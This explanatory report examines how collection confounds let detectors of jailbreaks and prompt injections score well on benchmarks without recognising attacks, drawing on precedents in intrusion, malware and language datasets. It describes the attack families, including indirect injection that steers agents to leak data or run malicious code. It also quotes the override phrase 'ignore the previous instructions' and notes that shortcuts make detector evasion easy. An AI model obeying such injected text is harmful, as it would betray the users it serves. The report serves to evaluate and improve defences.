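# Collection confounds and shortcut learning in benchmarks for detecting misuse of AI systems

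## How collection differences let a detector score well without recognising attacks

A misuse detector labels an input to an AI system, or a record of the system's actions, as attack or benign. Companies use these detectors on chatbots and on AI agents (programs in which a language model calls tools such as an email client or a code interpreter). Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled attacks and harmless examples. Most benchmarks take their attacks and their harmless examples from different datasets, so the two groups also differ in length, formatting, topic and authorship. A detector that responds to those incidental differences can score very well and still miss attacks from other sources.

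### Attacks and detectors

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) sorts malicious inputs into four families. Harmful requests ask outright for content that the developer restricts. Jailbreaks try to get past a model's safety training with role play, a fictional frame or some other device. Prompt injections plant instructions that override the ones the model should follow. In an indirect injection, the planted instructions are in an email, a document or a tool's output that the model processes on someone else's behalf. Extraction attacks try to obtain hidden system information, such as a password or the operator's standing instructions. When an indirect injection targets an agent, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also calls it "agent hijacking". The planted text steers the agent into harmful actions, such as sending out the user's private data or downloading and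 running malicious code.

These families have very little in common on the surface. A harmful request can be one polite sentence, and an injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence such as "forward this message to the following address", which counts as an attack only because of where it appears and who wrote it.

Detectors come in four main designs. A text classifier reads the text and returns a score. It is usually a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Released ones include Meta's Prompt Guard family and a classifier from ProtectAI, both of which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) evaluates. A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. A trace detector reads an agent trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. A judge is a general-purpose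 language model prompted to decide whether the input is an attack.

Text classifiers, probes and most trace detectors learn from labelled examples. If those examples come from the benchmark, the detectors can also learn its peculiarities. A judge with a fixed prompt is less exposed to this problem, but its developers can still rewrite the prompt until the judge does well on the same data.

### The measures

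Most detectors return a score and flag any example that scores above a threshold that an operator picks. At a given threshold, recall (also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity) is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are attacks, and it depends on both the detector and how common attacks are.

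AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign example, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. However, in *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks of a particular family when the false-positive rate was held to a strict limit. A collection confound can make the ranking itself meaningless outside the benchmark.

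### How the label comes to depend on the source

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so researchers collect them wherever they can and add harmless text from other sources. *DecipherGuard* (2025), for example, applied ten jailbreak methods to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts from four benchmark datasets, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. All 2,000 of its safe prompts came from a single dataset, Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chatbots. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, has more varied sources but a similar split. Its injections come from three public datasets and a set of templates. Its benign text comes from four other public collections, along with harmless prompts generated from the benchmark's own templates. Apart from the template material, no collection supplies both injections and benign text.

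Let Y be the label, with Y = 1 for an attack and Y = 0 for a benign example. Let S be the source, meaning the dataset, generator, model or procedure from which the researchers collected the example. S can be defined broadly or narrowly. For example, the survey *SoK* (2025) released JailbreakDB, a pool of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. According to the survey, an entry in the database's source column can identify a dataset, an aggregate collection or an attack method.

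If the share of attacks, P(Y=1|s), varies from one source s to another, then knowing the source helps to guess the label. A collection confound is a difference in how researchers collected attack and benign examples that predicts the label but isn't part of what makes an example an attack. Here, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark because of such a confound and fails when collection conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. That includes rules based on correlations found in nature, such as recognising cows by the grass under them.

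How much could a rule achieve if it saw the source and nothing else? Its best guess for each source is whichever label is more common there, so its accuracy is

A = Σₛ P(s) × max{ P(Y=1|s), 1 − P(Y=1|s) }

where P(s) is the share of the benchmark that comes from source s. When every source is a single-class dataset, all attacks or all benign, each maximum equals 1 and so does A. The jailbreak and safe prompts of *DecipherGuard* are such a case: "anything that is not from Alpaca is an attack" would be right every time, whereas calling everything an attack would be right 90.4% of the time. A pool that includes some mixed datasets can come close to this. The per-dataset counts for the 18-dataset benchmark that Fomin assembled put A at about 0.90, where the best constant answer would reach 0.53.

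A is meaningful only for a stated list of sources, because dividing the sources more finely can raise A but never lower it, and A trivially reaches 1 if every example counts as its own source. A is also an upper limit for rules that use only the source, and it doesn't show what any particular detector does. A detector is not given S, so it would have to infer the source from cues in the text, and whether it does so has to be tested.

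### An invented example

Suppose a research team scrapes its attacks from a web forum, and the scraping script leaves two blank lines at the end of most of them. The benign examples come from a cleaned instruction dataset, where few items end that way. A detector that checks only for the two blank lines could then flag 95% of the attacks and only 2% of the benign examples.

To get its AUROC, draw one attack and one benign item at random. The attack has the cue and the benign item lacks it with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and in those draws the ranking is right. Both have the cue, or neither has, with probability 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068, and these ties count half. The sum is 0.931 + 0.034 = 0.965. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the general result, which for a yes/no cue comes to

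AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

and here (1 + 0.95 − 0.02) / 2 is again 0.965. The team then deploys the detector. Real attackers do not post through the team's scraping script, and the blank lines turn up in 10% of attacks and 10% of benign messages alike.

| | On the benchmark | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Precision, with equal numbers of attack and benign items | 0.98 | 0.50 |
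| AUROC | 0.965 | 0.50 |

Nothing about the rule has changed between the two columns. It was always a rule about blank lines.

### Why a random split cannot expose the shortcut

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train on one part of the data and test on another. Suppose the team has 10,000 attacks and 10,000 benign examples and sets aside a random fifth for testing. The test set contains about 2,000 attacks, some 1,900 of them with the blank lines, and about 2,000 benign examples, some 40 of them with the blank lines. The blank-line rule again scores about 0.965 on this unseen data, with a standard error of roughly 0.003. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different fifth each time, gives about the same score all five times. Gathering ten times as much data from the same two places would shrink the standard error, but it would not reveal that the rule scores 0.5 when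 attacks and benign examples are collected the same way.

A random split can't expose a shortcut because it gives the training and test sets the same mixture of sources, so a cue that goes with the label in one goes with it equally often in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit both these pictures and a random test set: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. The network used position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and category. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data can show which rule a network has learned.

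Hospital data show the same mechanism at full scale, with measurements that prompt-attack research took years to match. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without a glance at the X-ray, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the joint test set. (The yes/no formula, applied to the counts for the whole dataset, gives about 0.857.)

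Source-only accuracy would not have shown this. Pneumonia is the minority label at both hospitals, so the best source-only guess is always "no pneumonia", and A is 0.897, the same as if the hospital were ignored. Both measures are therefore worth calculating when all of a benchmark's sources have the same majority label.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Their pneumonia model, trained on data from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the joint test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A joint score higher than both separate scores would be expected if much of the model's ranking came from placing one hospital's patients above the other's. The model scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

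The team then tested the explanation by building training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were distributed between the two hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on new images from those hospitals than it did after training on the balanced set, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is stronger evidence than a drop on outside data alone, because the researchers changed only the relationship between source and label.

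### What a confound is not

Several other faults can also make a benchmark score misleading, and the remedies for them leave a confound in place.

Label noise means that some labels are wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues audited two widely used sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. Relabelling would fix that. In the invented example, though, every label is correct, so a second team of annotators checking all 20,000 items would leave both the labels and the blank lines unchanged.

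Duplicates are a separate problem, because a detector can score well by memory if the same prompt, or a light rewording of it, appears in both training and test data. The risk is high in datasets that researchers build by transforming existing prompts. Each underlying request appears ten times among the jailbreak prompts of *DecipherGuard*, so a random split with four fifths for training and one fifth for testing would put versions of about 89% of the requests on both sides. *PIDS-Bench* sensibly filters out exact and near duplicates, but this kind of filter keeps prompts that share a source's formatting without sharing a sentence.

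Ordinary distribution shift is harder to tell apart from a confound, since both show up as worse results on new data. A shift is a change in the inputs between testing and use, whereas a confound is already in the benchmark, and a shift may expose it. Tehabsim and colleagues used Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of benign prompts. A detector called MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless messages to a chatbot, depending on the language model it was monitoring. If a detector still ranks attacks above benign text after a shift like this, a new threshold fixes the false alarms, and recalibrating on real-user prompts did reduce them. No threshold can fix the blank-line rule, because it ranks attacks no better than chance in deployment (AUROC 0.5). Some of MTK's extra false alarms could still come from a confound, because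 it scores a prompt by comparing its activations with stored examples from three benign datasets and three different malicious ones. The threshold test cannot settle whether they do.

A detector can also lose performance on outside data because the label means something different there, so this explanation needs ruling out. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied classifiers whose COVID-positive X-rays all came from one repository and whose negatives all came from another. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. The outside set defined a positive case by laboratory test, whether or not the X-ray showed anything, which might have explained the loss. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled it so that only cases with visible signs counted as positive, and the gap remained. They also swapped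 the left/right markers that technicians put on X-rays between positive and negative images. The predictions moved with the markers, and by more than they did after random swaps of equal size.

Finally, deliberate evasion involves an opponent who studies the detector and changes the attack to get past it, whereas the blank-line rule fails even without an opponent. Fomin treats the two separately because a detector that works on unfamiliar datasets may still miss attacks from someone who adapts to it. But a shortcut does make evasion easy, since the attacker only has to leave out a cue that the attack never needed.

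### When the cue is also evidence

Blank lines are an easy case because they have nothing to do with attacking. Suppose instead that the cue is the phrase "ignore the previous instructions", and that it also appears in 95% of the benchmark's attacks and 2% of its benign messages. If the phrase appears in only 30% of attacks in deployment, and still in 2% of benign messages, its AUROC falls from 0.965 to 0.64. The benchmark greatly exaggerates the phrase's value, but a detector that couldn't use it would still perform worse, because people who write injections do use those words. The phrase is associated with the label partly because of where the team collected its attacks and partly because of what an attack is, and the benchmark AUROC doesn't show how much each contributes.

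Medical studies had the same problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models still learned signals specific to the data source after known confounds were reduced by cropping the images to the lungs and avoiding large age differences between the groups. One possible signal is the patient's position, since ambulatory patients stand for an X-ray while those in intensive care lie down. Position reflects hospital procedure, but it is also related to how ill the patient is.

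Deleting the confounded columns is therefore not enough. Training a detector to ignore the source is hardest where the confound is worst. If every source contains only one class, the source determines the label, so this goal conflicts with training the detector to predict the label, as DeGrave and colleagues note for X-rays. A good result on outside data also does not prove that a detector is free of shortcuts. In their study, some cues, such as patient positioning, differed between positive and negative cases in the outside data too, so confounds may account for part of the performance the models kept there.

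## What intrusion, malware and language datasets had already shown, 1999 to 2024

Before anyone assembled a benchmark of prompt attacks, researchers had found collection confounds in datasets of simulated network traffic, Android apps, photographs and sentence pairs. Most of these cases led to a test that people who evaluate misuse detectors can still use.

### Simulated network traffic

An intrusion detection system watches a computer network for signs of attack. Comparing these systems requires recorded traffic, but real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so public collections leave most of the content out. In 1999 MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated a network instead, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, describe a test bed that imitated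 a small government site, on which they launched more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. The dataset had three weeks of training data and two of test data. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third training weeks contain no attacks, so that developers could use them to train anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else.

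Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, became suspicious because their anomaly detectors were catching attacks for reasons that made no sense. One detector reacted to the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that stops it from circulating forever. This value was exactly one lower in many attack packets than in the background traffic, though a real attacker has no reason to send packets with that value. Mahoney and Chan attributed the difference to the simulation, which used different physical machines to generate the attacks and the background traffic, even where both carried the same IP address.

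To see how well a detector could do by relying on such accidents, they wrote one that "could not possibly work". It checks a single byte of the packet that opens a connection. It records which of the 256 possible values occur in training, then raises an alarm when a new value occurs in testing. Using the third byte of the sender's IP address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The 1999 evaluation had allowed 100 false alarms, and the best four of its 18 systems had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

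The detector did so well because the simulated background was far too regular. In the two attack-free weeks, 29 different outside addresses opened connections to the simulated site, compared with 24,924 for a university server that Mahoney and Chan recorded. The simulated packets used 9 time-to-live values, while the real ones used 177. Because the training data varied so little, almost any new visitor looked like an intruder, even on a public web server, where new visitors are normal.

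Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic from the university server into both the training and the test data, and repeated the experiment.

| Byte that the detector examined | Simulated traffic only: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's IP address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's IP address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
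| Time-to-live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The zeros mean that the test traffic no longer contained any new values of that byte. The remaining detections were easier to explain. With the first byte of the address, for example, the detector found only one attack, which forges its sender addresses from an unassigned range. The real traffic came from one server, years later, and contained some attack attempts of its own, so it represented normal activity imperfectly. Still, it showed that most of the original detections depended on the simulation.

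The detector was trained without any labelled attacks, which shows that a benign collection that is too uniform is enough to create a confound, even when the model doesn't learn from both classes. This happened even though the developers of the simulation had been careful to inject errors, compose emails from the word statistics of English, and copy the mix of protocols from a real Air Force base. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) noted in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that researchers still used the dataset widely although its artefacts were known.

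The diagnostic from this episode is a detector too simple to work. If it scores well, the benchmark has a problem.

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked well for product recommendations and spam filtering but was little used for intrusion detection in practice. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that intrusion detection breaks assumptions that hold elsewhere. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things similar to what they have seen, but an anomaly detector has to find attacks that resemble nothing in its training data. Ordinary traffic also varies enormously, so unusual traffic is common and mostly harmless. Errors are a serious problem, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may mean a break-in. Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between detecting unusual activity and establishing that it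 is an attack. There was also very little good public data for testing intrusion detectors.

They advised examining a detector's successes as closely as its mistakes, and asking in each case what about the network activity led to the alarm. Researchers usually review the false alarms but not the correct detections. The time-to-live shortcut would never have appeared in a list of errors, because it produced correct answers on the benchmark.

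### Android apps from different years and different shops

Malware researchers had more data, since anyone can download apps by the million, and they reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known Android classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They kept that share fixed in training and testing and changed only the periods the apps came from.

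| How the apps were divided | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All training apps older than all test apps | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The score falls between the top and bottom rows mostly because the top-row classifier was trained on data that wouldn't be available in use, not because of a collection confound. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training data. In use, a classifier has to handle families that didn't exist when its developers trained it.

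The middle row has the confound. Researchers had often taken their malware from one collection and their harmless apps from another, and the two collections covered different years. Android gains new programming functions over time, so if all the malware predates a certain function, any app in the dataset that uses it is harmless. A classifier can learn this pattern without learning anything about malice. Comparing the middle and bottom rows doesn't isolate the size of this effect, because their periods differ in other ways too.

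Pendlebury and colleagues also showed how much the class ratio matters. The original MaMaDroid paper had reported its best result on a test set with 86% malware, while estimates for Android in the wild ran from 6% to about 19%. When 90% of both training and test apps were malware, MaMaDroid had an F1 score of 0.96 even with the apps in the right time order, compared with 0.32 at the realistic ratio. The 0.96 is only slightly better than the 0.95 from a rule that calls every app malware, which has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on such a test set. At 10% malware, the same rule scores 0.18.

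Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a remedy with three conditions. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, malware and harmless apps must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test set must match the share in the wild. Under these conditions, the ranking of classifiers changed. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three systems compared, but it came last when averaged over two years of testing, with an F1 of 0.32. DREBIN averaged 0.58, and a deep-learning classifier that used the same features as DREBIN averaged 0.64. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, adds that even classifiers that are continually retrained may not stay consistent over time. The time-ordered split is an equally suitable diagnostic for jailbreak prompts, which also change from month to month.

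In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls. The papers came from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped resolve disputes. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem well enough, was at least partly present in 27 of the 30 papers (90%). Spurious correlations, the pitfall closest to what this report calls shortcuts, were present in six (20%).

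The two percentages are not directly comparable, because only one includes partial cases. The lower one may also be an undercount. Reviewers often could not tell whether a paper suffered from spurious correlations, because its authors had not tried to explain the model's decisions, and the review gave them the benefit of the doubt. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative, prominent uses of machine learning rather than sampling them at random.

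They also re-ran some published methods. The clearest case concerns AndroZoo, the collection of Android apps that Pendlebury and colleagues had also used. About 80% of all apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese app markets. So a researcher who samples from the whole collection without checking where the apps came from gets harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese markets.

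Arp and colleagues built two datasets around the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to the first and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the second. With DREBIN's features, recall fell from 0.964 on the first dataset to 0.846 on the second, where both classes came from the same store. With another classifier's features, it fell from 0.883 to 0.734. Accuracy with DREBIN's features fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because harmless apps outnumber malicious ones ten to one.

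The drop alone could mean that malware that gets into Google Play is better disguised than malware in other markets. But the features the classifier relied on make the shortcut explanation convincing. The five that pointed most strongly towards "harmless" included the web address play.google.com, which indicates where an app came from but not what it does.

Another of their experiments shows how to distinguish the cues a model relies on from those the task requires. Researchers had tested programs that guess who wrote a piece of source code on entries to a Google programming contest, where many contestants paste the same personal template into every solution, including large parts that the solution never uses. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained,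 the loss was only 6% to 7%. The methods had relied heavily on the templates, but the remaining code contained enough personal style for them to recover most of the lost accuracy after retraining. A drop in accuracy after a cue is removed therefore doesn't mean that the task is impossible without it, and only retraining can show whether it is.

Arp and colleagues also examined network traffic and found much the same fault as in 1999. Kitsune, a detector that uses an ensemble of neural networks and computes 115 features per packet, had done well on a simulated infection with the Mirai malware. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows did better, with an AUROC of 0.998 against 0.968. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. In the recording, the attack floods the network, and harmless traffic appears to stop when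 the attack begins. Traffic from a real infection would probably be a tiny part of the total.

### Guessing the dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 well-known computer vision datasets an image came from. The datasets were supposed to represent the visual world in general, so they should have been nearly impossible to tell apart. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. It stayed well above chance when the images were cropped to show only cars, which suggests that the datasets differed in more than the kinds of scene they covered.

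They also trained recognisers for cars and for people on one dataset and tested them on the others. Performance usually fell, sometimes steeply. This was the more practical of the two results, because being able to tell which dataset an image came from isn't necessarily harmful. Most of the image collections contained cars as well as other things, so knowing the collection didn't reveal whether a picture had a car in it. If each dataset in a benchmark contained only one class, knowing the dataset would always reveal the class.

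Torralba and Efros used two diagnostics. The first is a classifier trained to identify which dataset an example came from, which measures how easily a model could recognise the source. Researchers have since trained such classifiers on prompts. The second is to test a model on datasets from other sources and measure how much worse it does than on its own.

### Half of the problem is enough

The earlier examples all involved data from two or more sources, such as two machines, two periods or two shops. Research on language datasets showed that a dataset written by one group of people can have the same fault.

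In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The developers of the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have been right about a third of the time, but it was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI.

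The reason is that people take shortcuts when they write to an instruction. If the premise is that a man is playing a guitar, a quick way to contradict it is "nobody is playing", and negation words such as "nobody" and "never" were more common in contradictions. A quick way to write something that follows from the premise is to be vaguer, with "a person" for "a man" or "an instrument" for "a guitar", and general words were more common in implied hypotheses. Hiring the same people to write both the attacks and the harmless examples in a benchmark therefore doesn't remove the confound, because they are still writing to two different instructions. For the same reason, the definition of a source has to include the procedure as well as the dataset.

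Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. Published models that read both sentences did much worse on the second group. The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, meaning that it sees too little of the input to solve the task properly. This is the strictest test described so far. Any accuracy above chance cannot come from the reasoning that the benchmark is supposed to measure. A score near chance does not rule out shortcuts that need both halves of the input.

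A model may or may not use a cue that is present in its data. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested this directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI judged whether a premise implied a hypothesis by checking whether the hypothesis's words also occurred in the premise. Few examples in MultiNLI contradict this rule, so they wrote a new test set, HANS, in which it gives the right answer only half of the time. For example, "The lawyer near the judge laughed" contains every word of "the judge laughed" but does not imply it.

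The models, including BERT, then one of the best language models available, did well on examples where the rule gave the correct answer. Where it gave the wrong answer, they scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that was merely confused by unfamiliar sentences would have scored closer to 50%, so such low scores are good evidence that the models were using the suspected rule. Adding similar examples to the training data improved the models' scores a great deal. This kind of test uses counterexamples on which the suspected shortcut and the correct answer disagree, so it only works if someone first suspects the right shortcut.

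By 2020 there were enough such cases for Geirhos and colleagues to propose a common vocabulary. It distinguishes shortcuts from overfitted rules, which work only on the training data, and from the intended rule, which still works when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues wanted tests on data from different conditions to become routine and warned against treating a high score as proof that a model has the ability named in the benchmark's title.

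### Blind baselines, 2024

The problem reappeared soon afterwards in research on large language models. Membership inference methods are meant to detect whether a particular text, such as a copyrighted book or a set of test questions, was in a model's training data. To evaluate such a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and comparable texts that were not (non-members). Companies rarely disclose their training data or set aside comparable texts, so researchers had assembled both groups themselves after the models were trained.

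In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight membership inference evaluation sets. For each set, they built a classifier that uses only the text, not the language model. In six sets, the members and non-members came from different dates. In the other two, researchers had tried to replicate how the training data were collected but had not quite succeeded.

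| Evaluation set | Why the groups differ | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Date | Recall at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Date | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Date | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Date | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | Date | Recall at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
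| arXiv, one month against the next | Date | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Imperfect imitation | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Imperfect imitation | Recall at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the blind classifiers were very simple. The members in WikiMIA are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards. A rule that checks whether the latest date in the text falls before 2023 found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, more than the best published method. A classifier based on which words occur found more of them. For one of the arXiv sets, it was enough to check whether a paper cited only work from before 2022.

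On three of the sets, the blind classifier beats the best published method by less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, its AUROC fell to 0.803 when Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both its training and its test data. That is still far above chance, but below the best published method's 0.880. The published methods may still detect membership, but these evaluation sets can't establish that, because a classifier with no access to the model can score about as well or better.

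LAION-MI, a set of image captions, shows that a confound can survive attempts to remove it. Its developers filtered the non-member images in the same way as the originals, translated the captions into English, trained a classifier to tell the groups apart, and kept a subset that the classifier had difficulty separating. The groups then looked alike on average, but unusual examples still differed, and a handful of rare words and phrases were enough to identify 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Misuse detectors also have to work at low false-positive rates, so matching two collections on average may not remove the confound at the rates that matter.

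Das and colleagues recommend testing membership inference only on models whose developers randomly split the data into training and held-out sets, so that neither date nor style is systematically related to membership. Designers of misuse benchmarks can't do the same, because they can't randomly assign whether an existing message is an attack. They can still use the blind baseline, but its result is harder to interpret. In membership inference, a text's wording is evidence of membership only through what it reveals about when and how the text was collected. A prompt's wording, however, can be real evidence of an attack, so a high blind score on a prompt-injection benchmark doesn't by itself prove a confound.

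## How prompt-attack benchmarks were assembled, and the first tests for false alarms, 2022 to 2024

Researchers began to describe prompt injection in 2022, and people who wanted to train or test detectors needed examples of it. They wrote attacks themselves, copied them from forums, ran games in which players invented them, and generated them with language models. Harmless text was easier to get because large collections of it already existed for other purposes.

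### Where the prompts came from

The simplest way to assemble a benchmark is to write a list of harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench are such lists, and they contribute 520 and 400 entries to Fomin's 18-dataset benchmark. Other researchers collected jailbreaks that people had already posted online. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) published 448 such prompts and 161 malicious queries in *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries*. A larger collection, summarised in SourcePulse's *jailbreak_llms*, has 15,140 prompts from places such as Reddit and Discord. Only 1,405 of them are jailbreaks, so the same search also brought in harmless prompts.

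Games produced far more attacks than lists did. In password games from the security company Lakera, players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. One game, Mosscap, produced about 224,000 attempts across eight difficulty levels.

Researchers usually create indirect injections by inserting the attack into some other text. BIPIA, from Microsoft, puts instructions into emails, code and tables. InjecAgent puts them into the result that a tool returns to an agent. Participants in LLMail, a Microsoft challenge, wrote whole emails that contained an attack.

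The harmless examples in Fomin's benchmark come mainly from instruction datasets, such as Dolly and OpenOrca, and from emails of the energy company Enron. Fomin merged two closely related datasets before testing, which left 17 datasets. Six of these contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The other six contain both, but in two of them more than 90% of the examples are attacks.

### What differs besides the attack

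Fomin's benchmark includes 10,000 Enron emails, all benign, and 9,998 LLMail emails, all attacks. Office workers wrote the Enron emails to one another around 2000, while participants in a security challenge wrote the LLMail emails about 25 years later. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by author, date, topic or layout, without detecting the instructions aimed at an AI system. Every LLMail entry has the word "Subject:", the subject line, the word "Body:" and then the text. Fomin gives email formatting as an example of a feature that identifies Enron directly.

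A shared system prompt can be an even easier cue. (A system prompt is the operator's standing instruction, which the model receives before the user's message.) Fomin's benchmark includes Mosscap and a smaller Lakera dataset, Gandalf. Both use the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password, LIGHTHOUSE, and instructs it never to reveal it. All 10,114 examples from the two games are attacks, and they make up about a fifth of the attacks in the benchmark. A rule that looks for the word LIGHTHOUSE in capitals would catch them all, presumably with hardly any false alarms. The benchmark has no harmless conversations under the same system prompt, which would break this link. Fomin did merge the two games before testing, so that a detector couldn't be trained on one and tested on the other with the same system prompt in both.

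Templates also fix where an attack appears. BIPIA's software can insert an instruction at the start, middle or end of a document, but Fomin used only the end. From those 15,000 examples, 95% of them attacks, a detector could learn to flag any document whose last sentence doesn't fit the rest, even though real attackers can put the instruction anywhere.

The format of a conversation can also reveal the label. All 1,054 InjecAgent examples are attacks, and each contains a system message, a harmless user request, a tool call, the tool's response and machine-readable descriptions of the available tools. Unless the benign datasets include similar records of tool use, a detector can learn to treat the tool descriptions as a sign of attack, and in deployment it would then flag agents for doing ordinary work. A later section covers other confounds in records of AI agents.

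Language is also confounded with whether a prompt is an attack. One dataset in the benchmark, named Yanismiraoui after its uploader, consists of 1,034 multilingual jailbreaks and no harmless prompts. The benign collections are largely in English, so a benchmark prompt in another language is more likely to be an attack. This correlation comes from how the collections were put together and is not evidence about people who write in other languages.

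Language models now write many of the examples, so their style is another possible cue. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained a prompt-injection detector on 20 public datasets and noticed that attacks in some formats, such as CSV files, were rare. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 435 attacks in 17 formats, including logs, web pages and configuration files. Their list of training data has no matching set of harmless files written by the same model, so the detector may have learned to treat both the formats and the model's style as signs of an attack. Their measurements, given below, suggest that these few hundred examples had a large effect.

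Prompt length varies widely between collections. In JailbreakDB, the pool of prompts released with *SoK*, the average jailbreak from a source called TrickLLM is 6,085 characters long, while the average AdvBench request is 73. (*SoK* doesn't state the unit, but the figures fit characters.) A detector could learn to treat very long prompts as attacks, and also single blunt sentences, depending on which harmless texts it is trained on alongside them.

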